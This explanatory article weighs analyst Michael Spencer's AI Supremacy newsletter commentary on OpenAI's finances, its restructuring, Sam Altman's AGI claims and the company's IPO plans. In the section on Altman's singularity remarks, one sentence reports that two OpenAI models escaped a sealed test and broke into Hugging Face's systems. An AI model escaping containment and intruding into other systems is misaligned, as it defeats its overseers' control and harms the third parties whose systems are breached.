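# Michael Spencer's AI Supremacy newsletter on OpenAI, Sam Altman and AGI

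## What is AI Supremacy, and who writes it?

AI Supremacy is a newsletter about the artificial intelligence industry. Michael Spencer, an independent analyst, has published it since about 2021 on Substack, a platform where writers email posts to subscribers and can charge for some of them. He regularly writes about OpenAI and is usually critical of it.

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. The company's stated purpose is to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for the benefit of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreed test for it. The Spectator Australia's *The race to superintelligence* (2025) briefly defines it as "human-level intelligence", one level below superintelligence. In AI Supremacy's *NotebookLM gets a Meta Llama Clone*, published on LinkedIn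 in late October 2024, Spencer cited a report by the news site Semafor about Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Microsoft supposedly had a right to 49% of OpenAI's profits unless OpenAI had reached AGI. Spencer commented that AGI "has no real legal definition", which would mean that a large sum depended on a condition nobody could check.

### Michael Spencer

Spencer's current biography appears on Reletter's *AI Supremacy* page, a directory listing stored on 28 November 2026. It opens with the flags of Taiwan and Canada and the words "Analyst, curator, researcher and emerging tech observer", and closes with "Self-made, no PhD. Strong opinions." An older biography, on Reletter's *Michael Spencer* page, describes him as an "amateur futurist" with 210,000 LinkedIn followers and two spells as a LinkedIn Top Voice, a badge that the site awards to selected writers. Sidestack, another newsletter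 directory, had nearly the same text in May 2025, but with 235,000 followers. The current version no longer includes "amateur", but his listed interests (AI, robotics, quantum computing, startups and investing) have hardly changed.

Spencer claims neither technical training nor inside access. The 2024 LinkedIn article reflects this, taking much of its news about OpenAI and Microsoft from other outlets, including The Verge, The Wall Street Journal and Semafor. Spencer adds his interpretation of who is losing, who is overpromising and what the money implies. His factual claims are therefore often only as reliable as the reports behind them, and his judgment is best assessed separately.

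Spencer describes his work to advertisers in much the same way. On *Michael Kevin Spencer*, his undated page for sponsors on the booking site Passionfroot, he writes that he curates and covers technology news. He reports 4.7 million impressions for his LinkedIn posts and articles over the previous year, and says AI Supremacy was number 35 among paid newsletters in Substack's technology section after a year and a half. He chose these figures for potential advertisers, but Reletter also lists the newsletter fairly high, at number 13 on one Substack chart and number 54 on another.

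Spencer meant the newsletter's name more as a complaint than as boosterism. In the 2024 AI Supremacy article, he explained that it refers to how American foreign and technology policy affect the world economy and the risk of conflict. He had just read a White House memorandum on AI and national security, and he thought that the American pursuit of supremacy "might actually be fairly dangerous for the world at large". His criticism of OpenAI is part of this wider suspicion of a few American companies and the government that favours them.

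AI Supremacy is one of several newsletters Spencer has written. In the later version of *Michael Kevin Spencer*, from May 2025, he calls it his fastest-growing newsletter and names Artificial Intelligence Report, on LinkedIn, as his other major one. Semiconductor Things covers the chip industry and went out about every two weeks in 2024. Reletter's *Artificial Intelligence Learning* page lists 150 issues of definitions and short how-to pieces. Spencer started that newsletter to complement AI Supremacy and another of his titles, A.I. Survey. Reletter's *BigTech and AI* page lists 91 issues on how large technology firms use AI.

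Spencer sometimes gives his views on OpenAI in these side publications. In BigTech and AI, he published a post titled "OpenAI's crimes against Studio Ghibli, copyright, culture and Art", about an OpenAI model that could produce images in the Japanese animation studio's style. In Artificial Intelligence Learning, he opened a piece on Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, by forecasting that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in annual recurring revenue in 2027 or 2028. Reletter lists Spencer as the only author of both newsletters, which makes these posts easier to attribute than many in AI Supremacy.

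### How the newsletter runs

AI Supremacy had published 1,043 issues by late November 2026. Reletter describes it as a five-year-old daily, but that many issues over five years is about four a week. The five latest on the listing, sent between roughly 19 and 26 November, suggest a similar pace. A writer who posts this often about a changing industry will make many quick judgments as well as considered ones.

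Some posts are free and some are for paying subscribers. Three of those five are labelled "Paid". On Substack, non-subscribers usually see only the title, subtitle and opening lines of a paid post, up to a cut-off the writer chooses, so they miss the argument that follows.

The newsletter also earns money from advertising, including paid company profiles. By May 2025 Spencer was offering companies a "Corporate Brand Deep Dive" from $2,500. The company supplies its origin story, quotes, images and public-relations talking points, and Spencer writes a profile of at least 2,000 words for AI Supremacy. He calls the result a journalistic piece with elements of "a quasi-sponsored post" and keeps full editorial control. He aims the offer mainly at early-stage startups, which OpenAI has not been for years, so it gives little reason to doubt his posts on OpenAI. There would be more reason to doubt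 a favorable profile of a small AI company. Elsewhere, in Artificial Intelligence Learning, he told readers that his piece introducing an audio app, Huxe, was neither sponsored nor an endorsement.

Spencer also publishes guest writers. Reletter lists twelve authors besides him. Judging by their biographies, four write about using AI tools: Daria Cupareanu, Sid Saladi, a writer who goes by Gencay, and Jeff Morhous, a software engineer whose subjects include the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Another four come from investing. Michael Fritzell researches Asian shares, Ayesha Tariq writes on markets and the wider economy, Joachim Klement is an investment strategist in London, and Weng Honn teaches stock investors to use AI. Three cover Chinese technology. CT Zhao used to work for the Chinese outlets Guancha and Global Times, Han Chen has contributed to the business publication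 Caixin, and Dermot McGrath spent twelve years in China and co-founded a venture capital fund. The twelfth, Valentino Zocca, has no description.

Nobody on that list says they cover OpenAI, though Codex is an OpenAI product. Spencer probably writes most of the commentary on the company's strategy and its chief executive. This is an inference from how the writers describe themselves, and Reletter does not count posts by author, so it supports only a presumption about who wrote any single post.

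### Whose view is a post?

Around 20 November 2026, AI Supremacy sent out a paid post titled "ANT, the IPO of the Century". The title refers to Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, but the subtitle describes a tutorial by Fritzell on a plugin for researching shares with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The post opens with "Hey Everyone,", a greeting Spencer uses in his own pieces, so he may well have written an introduction to Fritzell's article. In that case, the title might be Spencer's and the analysis Fritzell's, and anyone quoting the post would need to check who wrote each line.

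Other posts in the same listing have no byline. "Claude 2.0: The Feature Changes That Overturn How You Work", from about 26 November, promises a prompt for each new feature. Cupareanu, Morhous and Saladi specialise in such guides, but Spencer could equally have written it. "Meet Your Overlords: An Introduction to the AI Economy", from two days earlier, is about the chipmaker Nvidia and the spread of financial risk, so it could be industry commentary by Spencer or market analysis by one of the investors.

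A third kind of post consists almost entirely of other people's work. In April 2026, *The Biggest AI-as-a-Service Company in History*, a post on the library blog Stephen's Lighthouse, reproduced an AI Supremacy reading list of 65 articles and interviews about Anthropic and its products. The compiler, presumably Spencer, wrote that they "were all hand picked by me over a few days". The fifth item, marked with a flame emoji, is Ruben Dominguez's "Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue. Spending 4x Less". The claim is Dominguez's, not AI Supremacy's, and the emoji shows at most that the compiler thought the piece worth opening. The selection can't be read as one person's settled opinion, since it includes Gary Marcus on a "(possibly) terrifying" report about Anthropic's Mythos model and, directly below, Nathan Lambert on "misguided open-weight fearmongering" over the same model.

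### How far each kind of evidence goes

A full post under Spencer's byline is the best evidence of what he thinks, because readers can see what support he offers. In the 2024 AI Supremacy article, for example, he reports that OpenAI had disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world could handle AGI, and that the senior adviser Miles Brundage had left. He also writes that OpenAI broke up its safety teams to cut costs, but gives no source for this motive. Readers can therefore accept the event and leave the explanation open. In the same article, he doubts that OpenAI can cover its costs and accuses Altman of creating a "snakeoil quagmire" around AGI.

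Even an article signed by Spencer can include other people's words and estimates. The LinkedIn text puts the line "Claude now works more like a real data analyst" in quotation marks without naming a speaker, then repeats it a little further down without quotation marks, as if Spencer were making the assessment himself. He also borrows estimates of training costs from another writer, Alan Thompson, and quotes Brundage's warning that no laboratory is ready for AGI. Spencer sends readers elsewhere for the full-length version, so an argument's absence from the LinkedIn text is poor evidence that he never made it.

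Titles and subtitles are weaker because they are short and because they are written to get people to open an email. The title "Claude 2.0" suggests a new version of an AI model, and Anthropic did release a model called Claude 2 in 2023, but the subtitle makes clear that the post is about changes to the Claude app. In the Nvidia post's subtitle, the writer warns that "the risks travel a lot further than you think" but doesn't explain there how they would spread or whom they would hurt.

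Some titles do state a position, such as "Microsoft Funded a Competitor in OpenAI", from Reletter's listing of BigTech and AI. Spencer had argued this at more length in 2024, when he wrote that OpenAI's sales to businesses had put it in direct competition with Microsoft, its own backer. The subtitle asks whether someone on the right-hand side, evidently of a picture, looks like "a sincere AI bro". Altman is the obvious guess, but the subtitle doesn't name anyone, so it shouldn't be cited as Spencer's comment on him.

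When a post's opening lines are free to read, they can add a good deal to its title. Spencer opens his post on Studio Ghibli by charging that OpenAI runs publicity campaigns on Twitter, and that the Ghibli-style images were one of them, timed to coincide with Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The title alone would not have shown that he had more in mind than copyright. The opening lines leave open whether he could demonstrate that the timing was deliberate. His forecast about Anthropic's revenue is more useful in one respect, because it includes a date and anyone can check it against the figures when that date comes.

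Spencer also posts on LinkedIn and writes Substack notes, which are short public messages separate from the emailed newsletter. Both appear under his own name, so there is no doubt about whether a guest wrote them. A note is as good as an article for showing that he held a view on a given day, but less useful for showing his reasons, because notes tend to be quick and joking, and some mainly announce a longer post. A sweeping line in a note shows his mood about OpenAI that week, but only a full post, or the same judgment repeated over months, shows that he meant it as a considered position.

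## What does Spencer make of OpenAI's strategy and restructuring?

Spencer thinks OpenAI promises too much, loses too much money and fights too many rivals at once. His fullest free statement of this view is a Substack note of 3 November 2025, posted a few hours before he planned to publish a longer piece on the company's hopes for an initial public offering (IPO). The note is about 300 words long and reads more like a list of related complaints than a finished argument.

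Spencer calls OpenAI "a bit like the Tesla of AI" because it has so much competition and promises far more than its product delivers. Few of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, and the company is "bleeding cash like Amazon in the early days". It also relies on other companies' borrowing. Spencer says OpenAI talked Oracle, a software and cloud company, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, into so much debt for AI infrastructure that "it's almost criminal".

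OpenAI is taking on Apple in hardware, Meta in apps and advertising, Google in AI models, Anthropic in coding and China in infrastructure, while xAI, Meta and Google all have their own chatbots. Spencer describes this, with a laughing emoji, as "trying the impossible all at once".

Spencer criticises how OpenAI operates, but he doesn't predict in the note that it will collapse. His comparisons to Amazon and Tesla don't imply failure either, since both lost money for years before becoming two of the world's most valuable companies. He also enjoys writing about OpenAI, which he calls "a super fun company to blog about", and thinks a trillion-dollar IPO would be "so epic".

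### Do the numbers support him?

Spencer was right that few users pay. In a September 2025 plan for American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users and that most of them used it for free. Only 3% of US households pay for any AI product for personal use, according to an article summarised on the news-feed site FeedBagel.

OpenAI might still make money from everyone else through advertising. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by June 2026 the company was testing ads on free users and Go plan subscribers. Hancock, whom the broadcaster interviewed, doubted that ads suit this kind of product. An ideal assistant works in the background, so its users spend less time looking at a screen, and advertisers pay to reach people who are looking. If Hancock is right, OpenAI will find it especially hard to compete with Meta for advertising.

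The losses were real too. McIntyre's *OpenAI's $1 Trillion IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025. In May 2026 Outlook Business reported that revenue had reached an annual rate of $25 billion, but that OpenAI expected to burn about as much cash that year and did not expect positive cash flow until 2029.

Revenue has kept growing quickly since then. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, and the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, or a little over one dollar lost per dollar of revenue. Adjusted losses leave out some costs, so this isn't quite comparable with the 2025 figure, but sales have clearly grown a great deal relative to losses. Sales may have stalled more recently. Fortune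 reported in December 2026 that annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had barely moved in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The company counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

By comparing OpenAI with Amazon, Spencer partly concedes the argument for spending this much, that heavy early losses can pay for a dominant position later. Altman made that argument in a December 2025 interview, saying that OpenAI would spend its planned $1.4 trillion over a very long period and that people find exponential growth hard to grasp. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told podcasters that OpenAI would very likely become the next "multitrillion-dollar hyperscale company" (Roytburg, 2025). Huang has an interest in saying so because Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI's data centres need.

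The investor Vinod Khosla is a better source because he took the risk himself. He put $50 million into OpenAI when it was valued at $1 billion and had no clear commercial model, and he told his own backers that he knew the deal looked "foolhardy", according to Fortune (2026). By late 2025 the company was worth about 500 times as much. Khosla's paper gain doesn't prove that OpenAI's much larger spending now will pay off.

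One of Spencer's points can also support OpenAI's side. He praises Apple's caution about capital spending because the largest cloud companies were already running into capacity problems. But those problems presumably mean that customers want more computing than the companies can supply, which is a reason to build. OpenAI itself complained in late 2024 that it couldn't find enough computing power to meet demand, according to Fortune (2025). Spencer would need to show that customers will never pay enough to cover the cost of building, and he doesn't attempt that in the note.

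His case for worrying about debt is stronger. The analyst Gil Luria expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years, much of it borrowed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's future IPO frenzy* (2025). OpenAI's troubles could also spread to other companies, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and others have counted paper gains on their investments as income. If OpenAI had to raise money at a lower valuation, they would have to report paper losses, which would deepen any fall in the market. That hadn't happened by July 2026, when the blog put OpenAI's latest valuation at around $750 billion.

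Spencer's complaint about rivals soon gained support from OpenAI. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and ordered staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects. According to Fortune, he warned them of "rough vibes" and economic headwinds as competition increased. The order looks like an admission that the company had taken on too much. Spencer appears to have published no freely readable piece on the code red, so it is unclear whether he took it as proof that he was right.

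Spencer had good grounds for calling OpenAI's strategy unfocused. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, also faults OpenAI for lacking focus during three years of mostly unchallenged leadership, when it had plans for videos, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network. But OpenAI hadn't lost its lead to Anthropic decisively, and by mid-2026 the post's writer thought the contest between them was "too close to call".

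### Was the restructuring a costly settlement with Microsoft?

OpenAI changed its legal form a week before Spencer's note. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a "capped-profit" company, whose investors and employees could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in, up to 100 times (Guo, *Who are the Top Rivals of OpenAI in 2023?*). In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. A nonprofit foundation oversees it and holds shares worth roughly $130 billion, according to OpenAI's account of a members' event that week. Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion.

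Fortune (2025) noted on the day Spencer posted that the change made it easier for OpenAI to raise money and could lead to an IPO. Spencer focused more on what OpenAI lost, writing that it had faced "huge legal issues with Microsoft" and had come out of them "not unscathed", giving away a major portion of its equity.

Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure, as Fortune (2025) had pointed out that August, and time was short. A funding round led by SoftBank required OpenAI to finish by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), and tens of billions of dollars depended on this deal and an earlier one. Nolan (2025) wrote in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and its stake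 was worth about ten times that on paper.

"Giving away" is still the wrong description, because Microsoft already had a right to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, though not an ordinary shareholding. Gary Marcus, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's increasingly complicated relationship*, understood this right to have a cap so complex that it might take a lawsuit to settle. In the restructuring, Microsoft exchanged this capped claim for shares in a public benefit corporation, which has no limit on what its investors can earn.

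Whether the old or new terms cost OpenAI more depends on how much profit it makes. Suppose the old terms capped Microsoft's total share of profits at an amount C. Microsoft would receive 49% of profits until it reached that cap. Under the new terms it would receive 27% indefinitely, assuming OpenAI pays out all its profits and issues no new shares. The new terms would then cost OpenAI less until its total profits reached C divided by 0.27, or about 3.7 times C, and more after that.

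On this simple model, the settlement is costly mainly if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, and the rest of Spencer's note gives reasons to doubt that it will. He could fairly reply that OpenAI needed shares to sell in an IPO and had handed over more than a quarter of them, but OpenAI got something in return. Spyglass' *Microsoft & OpenAI* described the deal as a trade, with Microsoft approving the conversion in exchange for clearer and friendlier terms.

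Spencer also leaves out OpenAI's agreement in late October 2025 to rent $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, which would have helped his case. The Financial Times reported the deal in a piece that the forum user cyrano shared. OpenAI needed more computing power anyway, so the $250 billion isn't simply a cost of the settlement, but it does tie OpenAI closely to the company Spencer thought had got the better of it.

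A larger gap in his account is the nonprofit, which he doesn't mention. He treats the restructuring as a contest between two companies. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit was the main loser. It would have received any value above the cap on investors' profits, but the restructuring removed that cap. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares later, but Zvi didn't expect OpenAI to honour it.

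Tyler Whitmer gave a more mixed verdict in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. He regretted that the nonprofit had lost its exclusive control over AGI. But state attorneys general had rejected OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, which would have reduced the nonprofit to a minority shareholder that mostly made grants, and had secured terms that give the nonprofit's mission legal precedence in the new company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the restructuring to members by saying that it removed the biggest bottleneck in AI, access to computing power.

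### What had he written before?

In the November note, Spencer also writes that "I had to laugh" when the technology journalist Casey Newton called OpenAI a "generational company" in 2024. He adds that ChatGPT's lead had looked unstoppable at the time. This 2025 recollection flatters Spencer, so it needs checking against what he published in 2024.

Spencer's earlier work shows that he was already a critic of OpenAI. In a LinkedIn post from early 2024, A.I. Supremacy's *Top AI Articles of 2023*, he told readers that he was known for his "coverage (and criticism) of OpenAI". The articles he listed included "OpenAI Moves Fast and Breaks Things", "OpenAI's Illegal Activities Clouds Success" and "What OpenAI can do to Make ChatGPT Hype Real and Sustainable". The last title suggests he thought the hype was not yet real or sustainable, but perhaps could be. In October 2024, as the previous section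 described, he doubted that the company could cover its costs. This record makes the story that he laughed at Newton believable, but doesn't confirm it.

Spencer's newsletter also published a more optimistic view. In a 2023 guest post, Guo argued that OpenAI was well placed to keep its lead, and that Microsoft's backing made a new startup unlikely to outcompete it. He thought the biggest threats would come from large technology companies. Google did become a major threat, but so did Anthropic, a startup founded in 2021.

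Spencer's view of Microsoft seems to have changed. The early 2024 list includes the title "Microsoft is Eating OpenAI", which suggests a large company absorbing a small one. By 31 October 2024 he was writing about how the partnership had loosened, in a post titled "Microsoft Github No Longer Exclusive with OpenAI". According to its subtitle in BigTech and AI's archive, GitHub was opening its Copilot programming tool to several companies' models.

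On 2 September 2025, Spencer published "Microsoft Funded a Competitor in OpenAI". In the subtitle, which appears in a later copy of the same archive, he grants that Microsoft had gained cloud growth, equity and a share of OpenAI's revenue, then asks "but what did they give up?" Microsoft had already named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report about a year earlier, as GZERO Media noted in *Are Microsoft and OpenAI friends or foes?*

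In September Spencer asked what Microsoft had lost by funding OpenAI, and in November he counted what OpenAI had lost to Microsoft. Both can be true, since Microsoft might own more than a quarter of a company that takes its customers. But he doesn't weigh the two losses against each other in the note, so each piece gives only one side of his view.

### Did his IPO forecast come true?

Spencer thought OpenAI would most likely complete its IPO in early 2027, and he invited readers to imagine a big AI company listing at a trillion dollars in 2026 or 2027. He was following the news more than making his own forecast. Three days earlier, Axios had relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI might file by late 2026 at a $1 trillion valuation, and Axios had added that trading probably wouldn't start until 2027.

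Altman was less definite. He had called an IPO the "most likely" route, but on the day of Spencer's note Fortune reported him saying there was no specific plan. In December he said he was "0%" excited about running a public company, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*.

For a while in 2026, Spencer's date for OpenAI's listing looked too late. In May, Outlook Business reported that OpenAI was aiming to list in September at a valuation above $1 trillion. Wyatt, who edits an investor newsletter, wrote that traders on the prediction market Kalshi had raised the chance of OpenAI listing before Anthropic from 32% to 83%. He also mentioned that OpenAI had reportedly missed some internal targets for revenue and user growth.

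In June, OpenAI said that it had no fixed schedule for its IPO and that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", according to IBTimes UK's *Historic $1 Trillion IPO Bid*. By mid-July it had postponed the offering, as DSHR's Blog reported.

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Around 21 November, AI Supremacy sent out a post titled "Anthropic's IPO in Pictures", which Reletter lists without a byline. Spencer hadn't said in the note that OpenAI would go public before its rivals, but he discussed no other AI company's listing and mentioned Anthropic only as a competitor in coding.

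SpaceX arguably came before either of them. Elon Musk's company, which has owned xAI since February 2026, priced its June IPO at $135 a share, implying a value of $1.77 trillion, according to The Transcript Desk's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*. Whether that counts as the trillion-dollar AI listing Spencer imagined depends on how far you consider a rocket and satellite business an AI company. His early 2027 date for OpenAI is still untested, but it has already held up better than the September 2026 target.

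## What does Spencer make of Altman's leadership and AGI claims?

Spencer thinks Altman runs OpenAI without scruples and uses talk of AGI to sell it. He makes both charges at length in *OpenAI's crimes against Studio Ghibli, copyright, culture and Art* (Spencer, 2025), his fullest free piece on Altman, published in BigTech and AI on 1 April 2025. He writes that OpenAI's conduct left him sick to his stomach, and at one point he swears at Altman by name. Some of his sentences are therefore better evidence of how he felt that week than of what he would defend later.

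### Altman's dismissal and the safety departures

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for being "not consistently candid in his communications", and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the exact reasons for the dismissal were a mystery. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of later reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances inside the company. Nothing Spencer wrote about the dismissal at the time has been found, so it is unclear whether he sided with the board.

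Departures of safety staff picked up in May 2024, when co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the "superalignment" team they had led. The team had worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

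Spencer's first known judgment of Altman's leadership is from October 2024, when he wrote that OpenAI had broken up its safety teams to cut costs. In the later Ghibli post, he claims that Altman has "no ethical guidelines" in business and cites the "exodus of co-founders and talent" as proof. He also objects to OpenAI's work for the defence sector and to Altman's alliance with Peter Thiel, an investor with friends in the Trump administration.

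The departures suggest that many safety researchers lost confidence in OpenAI, and an outsider could reasonably hold that against Altman, but they don't support Spencer's broader charge that he has no ethics. Kokotajlo described a slow and uncoordinated exodus. Leike's complaint, that OpenAI gave his team too little computing power, was about priorities. Because computing power is expensive, his complaint gives some indirect support to the idea that money was behind the break-up, but OpenAI could equally have wanted those chips for its products. The company's own explanation was that it was moving the work into its other research teams.

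The people who left OpenAI had been preparing for AGI, and some of them for systems well beyond it. Their departures support the view that Altman was careless with a powerful technology, but lend little support to Spencer's view, in the same post, that OpenAI's talk of AGI is fantasy.

### What Altman has said about AGI

In his February 2023 blog post "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman argued that OpenAI should release more capable systems step by step to give society time to adjust. Spencer is not known to have replied.

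In September 2024, Altman said that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people, was possible within "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and the end of 2032, though Altman added that it might take longer. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion when he made the prediction. Spencer's "snakeoil quagmire" remark, made about a month later, is the closest he comes to a response, though he may have been thinking of Altman's AGI talk in general.

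In January 2025 Altman went further and wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally ..." (Al-Sibai, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*). The final phrase leaves him some room to define that traditional understanding later. Two weeks afterwards, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret, and Altman told fans to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). Spencer may have been responding to these claims in the Ghibli post that April, when he called the idea that OpenAI's models can reason or are leading to AGI "fairly fantastical".

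In June 2025, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", an essay named for the supposed point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Perry World House's *AI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes his claim that "We are past the event horizon", the physics term for the edge of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, treats the essay as both serious and meant to persuade, whereas Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". Spencer would presumably agree with Ars Technica, but no comment by him on the essay was found.

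After a quieter spell, Altman began predicting shorter timelines. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that superintelligence might be a couple of years away (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, 2026). By 25 July he was saying on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that it would be hugely positive. Riemer and Peter (2026) disputed this in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They also noted that, only days before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

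In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He wouldn't say that OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said it no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become "a marketing term" and that Brockman was treating it as one. Spencer appears to have made no freely available comment on the launch, but Brockman more or less conceded Spencer's complaint from two years earlier that AGI had no real definition.

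### Does Spencer treat such statements as marketing?

In late March 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to produce images in the style of Studio Ghibli, and people filled social media with cartoon versions of their family photographs. In his post about the Ghibli images, Spencer calls the trend "an OpenAI campaign with real dollars behind it", meant to draw attention away from Google's new model.

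Spencer's main evidence for a paid campaign is a tweet by Grant Slatton, who recommended sending your wife Ghibli-style pictures of the two of you and got about 35,000 likes. Spencer adds that OpenAI has a large communications team and that the timing suited the company. He cites no payment, document or witness. OpenAI could have chosen its release date to spoil Google's launch without being involved in Slatton's tweet, and people share pictures of their families without being paid. Spencer also complains that OpenAI joked about its chips melting, but a company surprised by the demand might have made the same joke. The claim of a paid campaign is therefore unproven, and it is much easier to believe that OpenAI was happy to profit from the craze.

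A reader who commented on the post raised a different objection, that other studios had copied Ghibli for years and nobody can copyright a generic style. The reader did agree with Spencer that the pictures lose their charm once everyone has one. Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, called AI animation "an insult to life itself" in 2016, about a demonstration of a grotesque creature. Spencer mentions the demonstration but still treats the remark as a judgment of the 2025 images.

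Spencer writes that OpenAI's "only focus" is selling more ChatGPT, and that the company needs diversions because the product isn't useful enough to sell itself. On this view, the cartoons and the promises of AGI are both diversions that help sell ChatGPT. Four days earlier, Barfield (2025) had reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers also saw the AI companies' claims as marketing spin.

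The timing of Altman's statements gives some support to Spencer's theory that they are marketing. Altman made his September 2024 and February 2026 predictions while OpenAI was raising money, and Brockman was launching a product. But OpenAI raises money so often that almost anything Altman says will fall near a funding round. He also played down expectations in January 2025, and that August he backed away from the term AGI altogether. Fortune (2025) found this striking, because AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions, and left open whether the change was itself a marketing move. If both bold and modest claims count as marketing, nothing Altman says could count against Spencer's theory, so it does little to explain any particular statement.

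### Insincere, oversold or far off?

Calling AGI talk hype can mean that Altman doesn't believe what he says, that ChatGPT falls short of what he promises, or that AGI is a long way off. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, Altman could oversell ChatGPT while sincerely believing what he says, and AGI could arrive when he predicts even if he doubts the prediction himself.

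Spencer plainly distrusts Altman, but he is inconsistent about whether Altman is lying or fooling himself. "Snakeoil" suggests a seller who knows the product is worthless, and the Ghibli post refers to a "con". But Spencer also accuses Altman and his allies of "fantasy and delusions of grandeur", and people generally believe their own delusions. He has no private message or inside account showing that Altman doubts his own public claims. The board's complaint about Altman's candour might have helped show this, but the board never explained publicly whether the complaint had anything to do with AGI.

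His case against the product is better. He writes that ChatGPT has a "stunning lack" of real-world usefulness and that GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest large model, was underwhelming, and he asks what readers should expect of GPT-5. This was a fair warning, as GPT-5 came out that August and fell short of the expected gains, according to Futurism (2025). In January 2025 he had made a similar complaint about Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which relied heavily on OpenAI's models, calling it a "product nobody wants" in a subtitle, according to BigTech and AI's archive.

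Spencer undermines the point about usefulness, though, by citing research by the economist Anders Humlum that found 41% of workers using ChatGPT for their jobs. He also expects ChatGPT to bring in more than $10 billion. People don't usually buy useless things for work in those numbers. Spencer might answer that they use it to cheat and to hold several jobs at once, which he calls "the new normal". ChatGPT would then be harmful but still useful to the person cheating.

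Spencer says less about AGI itself than his tone suggests. "Fairly fantastical" is a judgment about OpenAI's models, and he gives no date for AGI and no reason why another company couldn't build it. He doesn't explain what he means by reasoning, except to say that regurgitating other people's work doesn't qualify. A more recent hint is the subtitle of "Anthropic's IPO in Pictures", from November 2026: "American history has become a spectacle rather than an SI reality." If SI stands for superintelligence, the writer thought it hadn't arrived. But Reletter's listing gives no byline for that post, and many people who expect superintelligence soon would also say it isn't here yet.

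Spencer's texts best support the claim that OpenAI's products fall short of its promises. He asserts Altman's bad faith more often than he argues for it, and he has no developed view of when AGI will come.

### Public opinion and adoption

In September 2025 Spencer countered the hype with opinion polling, probably from a Pew Research Center survey, that showed a gap between the American public and AI's boosters. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that Americans were much more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that most wanted more control over it. In one of the starker results, 53% expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, while 16% expected it to improve this (HispanicAd, 2025, reprinting Pew's summary).

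The gap is real, but it is weak evidence of hype. People who fear that AI will erode creative thinking see it as quite powerful, as does Spencer when he warns in the Ghibli post that it may harm mental health and culture. Most of Pew's respondents were also willing to let AI help them with everyday tasks. TNW (2026) reported from newer Pew data that by June 2026 Americans were adopting AI tools faster than they were gaining confidence in the institutions meant to govern them. Unpopularity could still drive away OpenAI's customers or lead to regulation, so the polls are more relevant to its business than to what its models can do.

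Adoption figures are more relevant, and "Going Short on Generative AI", which AI Supremacy published in November 2025, cites some. Going short means betting that a price will fall, and either Spencer or one of the newsletter's investing guests could have used the phrase. The byline is unconfirmed, so the article shows what Spencer was willing to publish, but its argument may not be his.

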